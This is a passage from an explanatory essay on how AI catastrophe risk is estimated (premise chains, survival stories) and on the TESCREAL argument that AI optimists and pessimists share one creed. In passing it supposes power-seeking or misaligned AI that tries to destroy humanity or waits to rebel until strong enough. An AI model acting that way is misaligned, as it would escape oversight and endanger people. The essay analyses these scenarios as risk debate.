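A chain of premises describes only one route to disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* divides the total risk into disasters that follow the specified route and those that don't. For instance, people might permanently lose power through many small changes, without any single catastrophe. For this reason, Carlsmith accepted that the product of his premises' probabilities was a lower bound, even for disasters caused by power-seeking AI, and would have added a percentage point or two.

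Omitted routes to catastrophe matter most when the original total is small. Suppose the optimist in the made-up example also sees a 3% chance that a small group will use an obedient AI to seize permanent power. The overall risk rises from 1.4% to about 4.3%, a larger increase than any single swap produced.

Pessimists often argue that there are many routes to disaster. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Carlsmith's chain, in which every condition must hold, with a 2022 essay by Soares in which any one of several conditions is enough. Five independent routes, each with a 10% chance, would produce a combined risk of 41%.

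The opposite approach is to list the ways people could survive. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four:

- Scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research.
- Powerful AI has goals that don't lead it to destroy people.
- People can reliably detect and disable any AI that tries.

Catastrophe requires all four stories to fail. If each has a 50% chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 6.25%. But both camps rule out the first story, which raises the risk to 12.5%. Anyone who also thinks a ban is impossible, as Goertzel does, should put the risk at 25%.

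This method can overstate the risk by missing a way to survive. Dung's example is many misaligned AIs keeping one another in check. He recommends using both methods, because a list of disasters gives a lower bound on the risk and a list of survival stories gives an upper bound. If the lower bound is above the upper bound, at least one estimate must be wrong. In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that their method gives an upper bound but doubt that it overstates the risk by much, since their stories cover most of the plausible ways to survive.

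### A chain of things that must go right

Soares thought Carlsmith's method made survival look too likely, because disaster required every premise to be true, so a single false premise meant survival. He suggested also writing survival as a set of conditions that must all hold. In his example, humanity needs at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. Chances of 50%, 75% and 60% would make survival 22.5% likely, though he stressed that these were not his own estimates.

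The made-up example can be turned round in the same way. Suppose a good outcome requires all four of the following, and subtract each original percentage from 100 to get its chance of going right:

| What must go right | Pessimist | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
| The AI has good goals | 10% | 70% |
| Any error in them is harmless | 10% | 70% |
| People correct mistakes in time | 20% | 70% |
| Merger keeps humans safe | 5% | 50% |
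| **Good outcome** | **0.01%** | **17%** |
| **Catastrophe** | **99.99%** | **83%** |

The optimist's risk has risen from 1.4% to 83%, although their opinion of each premise is unchanged. Merger has also gone from the least important premise to the most important, accounting for 31% of the gap between the camps' chances of a good outcome. The camps' estimates of the chance that merger fails differ by less than a factor of two, but their estimates of the chance that it works differ tenfold.

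This second chain is too strict. An AI with exactly the right goals would need no correction, and people could be safe without merging with it. Carlsmith objected similarly to Soares's example, since humanity might survive even with less than twenty years to prepare. But an optimist who gives the strict chain a 20% chance of being right, and the original chain 80%, should put the risk at about 18%. How the premises fit together can therefore matter more than any single premise.

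The pessimists' case for a strict chain is better for the number of AIs. If developers build fifty superintelligences, and each independently has the optimist's original 1.4% risk of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is about 50%. If they all succeed or fail together because they share training methods, the risk stays at 1.4%. It could also stay low if the first safe superintelligence protected people from the others, but Soares and Yudkowsky doubt that anyone will build a safe one first.

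## Do the two camps hold one creed?

Two people can agree about what superintelligence could do and what kind of future would be worth having, even if one puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% and the other at 60%. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former transhumanist, think this agreement matters more than the gap between the estimates. They place optimists and pessimists in one bundle of ideologies, which they call TESCREAL. Many of the people they include reject the label.

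A creed is a set of beliefs that a group expects its members to affirm. Some writing about AI takes this form. Many sentences in the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's 2023 manifesto begin "We believe", and The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes a "creedal note" in it. But no pessimist would sign the manifesto, so any creed the two camps share would have to come from somewhere else.

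### Gebru and Torres's argument

The acronym stands for seven ideologies, roughly in the order in which they appeared.

| Ideology | Main idea | Some people Torres links to it |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to go beyond the limits of the human body and mind | Julian Huxley, Bostrom |
| Extropianism | An early, libertarian form of organised transhumanism | Max More |
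| Singularitarianism | The singularity is coming, and people should help to bring it about | Kurzweil, Yudkowsky |
| Cosmism | Humans will merge with technology and spread through the universe | Goertzel |
| Rationalism | People can learn to reason better and should use this on the biggest problems | Yudkowsky |
| Effective altruism | Evidence and reason should guide efforts to do the most good | William MacAskill, Toby Ord |
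| Longtermism | Improving the very distant future is a key moral priority | Bostrom, Nick Beckstead |

Gebru and Torres published their full case in the journal First Monday in April 2024. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents the paper as an answer to how AGI became such a dominant goal.

Gebru and Torres begin with the history of eugenics. In the early twentieth century, eugenicists tried to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. A second wave later in the century hoped that parents would choose to improve their own children with new technology. Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Gebru and Torres argue that the other ideologies grew out of transhumanism and kept some of the eugenicists' attitudes, including their ranking of people by intelligence.

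They also point to the overlap in people. Yudkowsky and Kurzweil both took part in the Extropian movement. Yudkowsky then founded Rationalism, Bostrom worked with him, and Bostrom's institute at Oxford shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. The Singularity Summit, which both camps attended, helped DeepMind find its early funding. Torres compares the result to suburban sprawl, in which towns merge until their borders are no longer visible.

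They also find one vision of the future throughout the bundle, in which machines bring abundance, people live indefinitely, and their posthuman descendants fill the galaxies. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (Truthdig, June 2023), Torres used this vision to explain the two camps. People wanted AGI as the quickest way to utopia, but as it came closer, some began to fear that it would destroy them and their utopia. On this account, "doomers" and "accelerationists" disagree about how to reach the same utopia.

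Torres has since strengthened the claim. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), they call the quarrel a family dispute and a "clash of eschatologies" (accounts of how history ends). They now include effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement for fast, unregulated AI development that has no letter in the acronym. In *Skeptical of the TESCREAL acronym?*, a defence posted on LessWrong, Torres compares Yudkowsky with Guillaume Verdon, the best-known advocate of e/acc, and finds "really only one significant difference": Yudkowsky wants superintelligence to adopt human values, while Verdon doesn't mind if it has its own.

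### Ozy Brennan's reply

Ozy Brennan, a writer in the rationalist community, concedes in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* that even Yudkowsky and Andreessen share some assumptions: human minds aren't unique, the future will soon become very strange, AI will do much to shape it, and minds descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares this with American politics, where Republicans and Democrats seem to agree about very little, but a medieval peasant would notice that both believe in elections and free speech.

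Torres makes nearly the same comparison with a map, on which the seven ideologies occupy different places up close but look like a single cluster from across the room. Brennan and Torres therefore agree on much of the evidence but disagree about the level of detail at which to compare the ideologies.

Brennan's main complaint is that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all. This is unfair, since Torres warns in the 2023 article that members differ and that not all of them hold the most radical views. But Torres also defines a "TESCREAList" there in two ways, as a person who "endorses most or all" of the bundle and as anyone "linked to more than one" of the ideologies.

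Any two members must share at least one belief if membership requires at least four of the seven, but they may share none if it requires only two. For example, one could be an Extropian and a cosmist, and the other a rationalist and an effective altruist. Torres's later defence also requires a member to want to create a posthuman species.

| Person | Linked to more than one ideology | Endorses most or all of them | Wants a posthuman species |
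|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Goertzel | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Andreessen | Yes, by his own description in 2023 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Effective altruist who reads LessWrong and gives only to malaria charities (hypothetical) | Yes | No | No |
| Pessimist who works with effective altruists and wants humans to stay as they are (hypothetical) | Yes | No | No |

The stricter condition answers much of Brennan's complaint, but it leaves out people who fear superintelligence and don't want a posthuman future. It therefore can't be used to show that pessimists as a group belong to the bundle.

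Brennan's case is stronger on longtermism. Torres calls it a major reason for the fear of AGI, because longtermists care most about the trillions of people who might never be born. Brennan replies that people who worry about AI mostly expect it within decades, when it could kill people alive today. At the odds Soares gives, even a small gain in safety would justify a ten-year halt for the sake of people alive today alone. But Torres has some evidence. When someone asked Yudkowsky how many people could die to prevent AGI, he answered that enough had to survive to leave "a chance of reaching the stars someday". He seems to worry about both people alive today and future generations, and either concern would be enough for him to want a halt.

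Brennan doesn't answer the argument about eugenics at all, although it comes first in the 2024 paper.

In 2026, according to Religion News Service, Brennan also objected that Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, whereas many AI safety advocates expect it either to kill everyone or to make people immortal. If so, Andreessen is closer to a forecast sceptic than an optimist, and we can learn little from his quarrel with Yudkowsky about what divides people who expect superintelligence. This objection is hard to reconcile with Brennan's earlier essay, in which Brennan wrote that both men expect a very strange future. Andreessen's own writing supports either reading, since he also hopes that AI will help to cure all diseases and achieve interstellar travel.

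### Hughes, Sennesh and other objectors

James Hughes, who runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a neuroscience researcher, replied to Torres from the left. In "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL" (2023), they called the TESCREAL bundle a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with incompatible tenets. They discussed the subject again on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025).

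Torres relies on published manifestos, joint papers and conferences that anyone could attend. The links may be weaker than Torres thinks, but the argument is not a conspiracy theory, because it doesn't allege a secret plan.

Their point about the left is better. Hughes's institute, the IEET, has favoured a universal basic income and the regulation of human genetic engineering. It generally expected change to accelerate but tried to "resist millennialist fever dreams", according to its paper *The Technoprogressive Agenda After Fascism*. So a person can be a transhumanist without libertarian politics or the hope of a sudden paradise. In a later defence, Torres describes the core of the bundle as "a libertarian version of transhumanism". This allows for transhumanists like Hughes, but it is no longer a claim about transhumanists in general.

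Other people placed in the supposed bundle don't recognise it. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, says he has never met a cosmist. Torres can point to Goertzel, who wrote a cosmist manifesto and held a title at Yudkowsky's institute, though he rejected the institute's central fear. His title shows that he and Yudkowsky knew each other, but it is weaker evidence of what they believed.

Torres also claims that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist. A reader of the LessWrong defence guessed the figure was 5–10% of adults there. Neither cites a survey. Brennan adds that many people who work on AI have never heard of any of these ideologies.

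### A list of shared beliefs

The simplest way to test for a creed is to write down its articles and see who accepts them. For optimists and pessimists, the list might be:

1. Machines far more intelligent than people will probably arrive soon.
2. They will transform the world.
3. A mind doesn't have to be biological.
4. A future with much longer lives and greater minds than ours is worth wanting.
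5. People should build superintelligence one day.

Kurzweil, Goertzel, Yudkowsky and Soares accept all five articles, though most people outside these circles would find at least some of them strange. Yampolskiy accepts the first four but rejects the fifth, because he thinks nobody should ever build a superintelligence.

The leaders' views are poor evidence of what everyone else believes. Some people at Soares's Harvard talk worried about AI but knew little about it. Few newcomers are likely to have strong views on whether minds can run on computers. As more of the public comes to fear superintelligence, more pessimists will probably accept the first two articles of the creed and ignore or reject the others.

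A list also can't show how much an omitted belief matters. The Eastern and Western churches recited almost the same Nicene Creed for centuries, but the Western addition of a single word about the Holy Spirit helped split them. Torres dismisses the disagreement over whether AI will share human values as a "narcissism of small differences", but Yudkowsky thinks everyone will die if developers get this wrong, so in his view no difference could matter more.

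By this test, many of the founders hold one creed. It doesn't cover the camps as a whole.

### Do the beliefs hold each other in place?

In "The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics" (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse defined a belief system as a set of ideas bound together by "constraint". Constraint means that we can predict some of a person's beliefs at a given time from others. An American who opposed expanding Social Security, for example, probably also opposed federal aid to education. Constraint also means that changing one belief puts pressure on the person to change others.

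Converse measured the first kind with correlations, which run from −1 to 1. The correlations between pairs of domestic issues averaged 0.53 among candidates for Congress and 0.23 among the public. The candidates had belief systems in his sense, while most voters had loose collections of opinions.

Torres makes a claim of this kind. Torres writes that transhumanists in Silicon Valley probably believe in the singularity, that those who believe in it probably expect digital posthumans to colonise the universe, and that those who expect this probably want to use superintelligence to bring it about. A survey could check each step. If every "probably" means 80%, a transhumanist has only a 51% chance (0.8³) of holding all three other views. That would still be striking if hardly anyone else held all three.

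Converse thought that constraint can come from social groups as well as from logic, since people often pick up a package of beliefs from their group without seeing why the parts belong together. Overlapping communities, the second part of Gebru and Torres's case, could produce such a package.

But the package leaves out the question that divides the camps. In a hypothetical group of 100 optimists and 100 pessimists, everyone expects superintelligence, but 90 of the pessimists and 10 of the optimists want a halt. Someone who knows only that a person in this group expects superintelligence will guess their view on a halt correctly half the time. Someone who also knows whether the person expects AI to have good goals will be right 90% of the time.

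Yudkowsky's change of mind is an example of the second kind of constraint. His forecast stayed the same and gave him no reason to choose between speed and a halt, but his new belief about an AI's goals did.

None of the three large studies of disagreement over AI risk calculated Converse's measure for people who expect superintelligence. Field's survey of machine-learning researchers comes closest. Its respondents fell into two clusters, those who saw AI as a controllable tool and those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent. By Converse's test, the two camps probably hold separate belief systems even though both expect superintelligence, but Field's sample includes too many people who doubt superintelligence is coming to settle the question.

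### Opposite answers, same pattern

Field's two clusters could also be the two ends of one scale. In "Neither Ideologues nor Agnostics" (2014), Delia Baldassarri and Amir Goldberg studied this possibility in American politics by looking for people who organise issues in the same way, whether or not they take the same side.

Their method compares how each person's answers differ from one question to the next. Here is an invented example, with answers from 0 (strongly disagree) to 10 (strongly agree).

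| Statement | Optimist | Pessimist | Critic of both camps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI will probably have good goals | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| People will correct its mistakes in time | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Companies should develop it faster | 9 | 1 | 1 |

The optimist and the pessimist give strongly opposed answers to every question, but both think the case for speed depends on whether AI will be good and whether people can correct it. The critic agrees with the optimist about correcting mistakes and with the pessimist about speed, perhaps because the critic is thinking about lost jobs and biased software. Baldassarri and Goldberg would group the optimist with the pessimist and place the critic separately.

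In surveys from 1984 to 2004, one group of Americans held views that followed a scale from liberal to conservative. This group included both committed liberals and committed conservatives. A second group kept moral and economic issues separate, so its members might be conservative about one and liberal about the other. A third group's views showed little pattern.

If optimists and pessimists turned out like this, it would explain why Gebru and Torres find them so alike and why their members find the comparison baffling. The two camps treat the same questions as important and agree on what would follow from each answer, but they give opposite answers. Sharing a way of organising questions is different from sharing a creed. Few people would say that liberals and conservatives share an ideology because each can predict what the other will oppose.

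### Shared concepts in a different order

The political theorist Michael Freeden offers a test that relies more on interpretation than measurement. In *Ideologies and Political Theory* (1996), he described an ideology as an arrangement of concepts. Some are at its core, others are next to the core and help define it, and the rest are at the edges. Liberals and socialists both value liberty and equality, but they arrange these concepts differently and so mean different things by them.

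The camps also use many of the same words.

| Concept | Typical place among optimists | Typical place among pessimists |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | Core: it is how people solve problems, including those that technology causes | Next to the core: good once people can control the results |
| Control | Next to the core: it grows out of markets, merger or experience | Core: nothing else is safe without it |
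| Intelligence | Valuable, and for some people the purpose of history | A means to any goal, good or bad |
| Human survival | Can include merged minds, and for some people machine successors | Requires that what people value survives |

How far Yudkowsky and Verdon differ on "human survival" depends on whether an uploaded person counts as having survived. Torres calls Yudkowsky "pro-extinctionist" because he would accept a future in which posthumans have replaced biological people. Brennan, whom Religion News Service interviewed, considers Yudkowsky one of the most strongly anti-death people they have met, and thinks that an upload with someone's memories and preferences could still be that person. If so, Yudkowsky wants everyone to live. If uploads are only replacements, he looks more like Verdon, though Verdon would also accept successors that have no connection with any human, which Yudkowsky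 would regard as a catastrophe.

Freeden also describes "thin-centred" ideologies, which have too few core concepts to answer most political questions and rely on other ideologies for the rest. Belief in the singularity fits this description well. It doesn't settle wages, taxes or who should own the machines, so Extropians could combine it with libertarianism. Hughes combines a milder belief in accelerating change with social democracy.

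Under Freeden's test, the camps are two related ideologies. Brennan compares their hostility to that of Lutherans who hate other kinds of Lutherans most.

### What each camp wants people to do

The camps disagree most sharply about what to do. Accelerationists say "let it rip", while Yudkowsky says "shut it down". Torres argues that they disagree only about timing, because Yudkowsky also wants superintelligence once someone has solved alignment.

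Timing can account for most of the disagreement, though. If alignment takes fifty years, the two camps will spend those years on opposite sides of AI treaties and laws, and a shared plan for 2080 will have little effect on how they act before then.

Longtermism, one of the shared ideologies, can support either side. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, a 2025 paper on the beliefs of AI executives, describes it as a possible reason to warn about existential risk or to pursue AGI, in both cases for the sake of future generations. The paper groups people by whether they think technology is superior to every other way of solving problems, rather than into these two camps.

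Sorting people only by what they want done also produces some surprising groupings. Brennan notes that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. That puts Torres closer to Yudkowsky than to Verdon, and closest to Yampolskiy. Altman, who calls for limits on recursive self-improvement, would move somewhat closer to the pessimists. Prescriptions are therefore a poor way to define what either camp believes, or what the two believe in common.

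### Waiting for the millennium

Torres describes TESCREAL as a secular religion, with immortality, a heaven in space, resurrection for people who have their bodies frozen, and a god that its believers build. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard, likens the camps to sects or denominations. These parallels may help explain why the ideas appeal to people, but they have no bearing on whether the ideas are true, since a forecast can resemble a prophecy and still be correct.

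The closest religious comparison is a dispute among Protestants over when Christ will return. The Book of Revelation describes his thousand-year reign, the millennium. Premillennialists believe he will return before it, after the world has grown worse. Postmillennialists believe he will return after it, once Christians have brought about a golden age by spreading their faith and reforming society.

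Postmillennialists and premillennialists shared a prophecy but acted on it differently. The American revivalist Charles Finney told his audience in 1835 that the millennium could come to their country in three years if the church did its duty. Postmillennialists like him supported the abolition of slavery and other reforms. Dwight Moody, a premillennialist who preached later in the century, saw the world as a wrecked ship and his task as getting people into the lifeboat.

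Kurzweil resembles the postmillennialists, because he expects steady improvement to end in a transformed world. Some postmillennialists may even be intellectual ancestors of the optimists. In the comments on *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, its author mentions Richard Price, the eighteenth-century minister who published Thomas Bayes's theorem on probability. Price saw human progress as God's providence leading up to the Second Coming. Rationalists, who use Bayes's theorem constantly, are mostly unaware of this.

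Pessimists and premillennialists both expect disaster, but premillennialists believe that God will put things right afterwards and that nobody can prevent what he has planned. Yudkowsky expects no rescue and campaigns for a treaty. He thinks the outcome depends on human effort, which makes him closer to Finney than to Moody.

Both kinds of millennialist count as Christians because they agree about so much else, such as God, scripture and salvation. The Nicene Creed says that Christ will return to judge the living and the dead, but it doesn't mention when the millennium comes, and many churches let their members believe either account. Optimists and pessimists about AI share far fewer other beliefs, and they disagree about the main subject that both camps exist to discuss.

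The AI camps also differ from religious millennialists in that events can test much of what the camps predict, such as Kurzweil's date for human-level AI. So far, people who expected rapid progress have been more accurate. A religious forecast can also fail if it includes a date, as the followers of William Miller learned when Christ did not return on 22 October 1844. But most millennialists avoided dates, so no particular event could prove them wrong.

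The likeness to millennialism is stronger for the most important predictions. No experiment can safely show in advance whether a superintelligence will kill everyone. A pessimist can explain a long run of well-behaved models by saying they were too weak to rebel, and an optimist can treat each accident as a lesson that makes the next system safer. Both answers could be right, but people who give them should say what evidence would change their minds. Otherwise their forecasts will be as hard to test as the millennialists' were.

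### What the label is for

Whether it makes sense to put the two camps under one name depends on the name's purpose. Writing in The Immanent Frame, van Geuns offers "AI secular religion" as "an anchoring term for where to look" when people expect miracles from a new age. This is a modest use, since researchers can use the term to choose where to look without assuming what they will find.

The TESCREAL label works fairly well for tracing history. Altman has credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI and called him "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. A history of the AI companies that left out the pessimists would be a poor one. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, objects that the label is polemical and ignores many other strands in the history of AI. Torres challenges critics like him to explain the race for superintelligence without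 mentioning all seven ideologies.

Lazar could accept the challenge and still be right, because the seven ideologies may all belong in a complete history without explaining most of it. I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965, about twenty years before the Extropians. Effective altruism owes a great deal to Peter Singer's 1972 essay on famine, which has nothing to do with machines. Torres also agrees that Microsoft and Google want profits.

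Tracing descent can also go too far. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* applies the critics' own method to them. It groups 23 labels under the acronym "R9PRESENTATIONALism" and traces them back to Catholic and Anglican attacks on Calvinism. One comment asked whether the post was satire, and another doubted that secular critics of the singularity were continuing a centuries-old religious quarrel, though other comments defended the idea or called it interesting. Gebru and Torres have much better evidence, because many of the people they connect knew and worked with one another. But even when a close connection shows where a belief came from, it doesn't show what its holder does with it.

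The label helps predict only some of what people believe and do. It might help in guessing who has signed up to have their body frozen, or who thinks minds could run on computers, but it is nearly useless for guessing who will support a halt. Gebru and Torres do predict that members of both camps will neglect the harm AI does to people now. Brennan replies that large effective altruist funders divide their money between helping present and future people. Researchers could test the prediction by comparing what members of each camp fund with what similar donors outside the camps fund.

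Blame requires the most care, because it depends on what particular people did and could have foreseen. Torres concedes that it "isn't entirely inaccurate" to call TESCREAL a term of abuse, since Torres and Gebru introduced it for people they consider dangerous. One reader objected that this builds an accusation into what looks like a description. Torres's evidence includes a racist email that Bostrom sent to the Extropian mailing list, for which he apologised after Torres found it. The email is evidence about Bostrom but not about Soares or Kurzweil.

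The camps blame each other just as freely, and neither Andreessen nor Yudkowsky would accept a label that made him responsible for the other. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in April 2026, Andreessen wrote that "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" were responsible for their followers' violence. Yudkowsky condemned the attack and put some of the blame on accelerationists.

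A shared label can also hide differences in what people do. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which builds on Gebru and Torres's work, argues that the threat of an apocalypse spurs members of the bundle to develop superintelligence first. That is a fair criticism of companies that race because they trust themselves more than their rivals, but it doesn't fit MIRI, which wants every company to stop. Yudkowsky may still bear some responsibility for interesting the founders of the racing companies in AGI, but he could have helped start the race without sharing their reasons for joining it.

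The same paper also argues that the optimists' and pessimists' visions of a future for all humanity leave out Black people and other marginalised groups. This charge applies more evenly to both camps. To answer it, an optimist with a plan for abundance and a pessimist with a plan for alignment would each have to show who had a say in the plan and who would benefit, which neither can do by arguing that the other is wrong about the risk.
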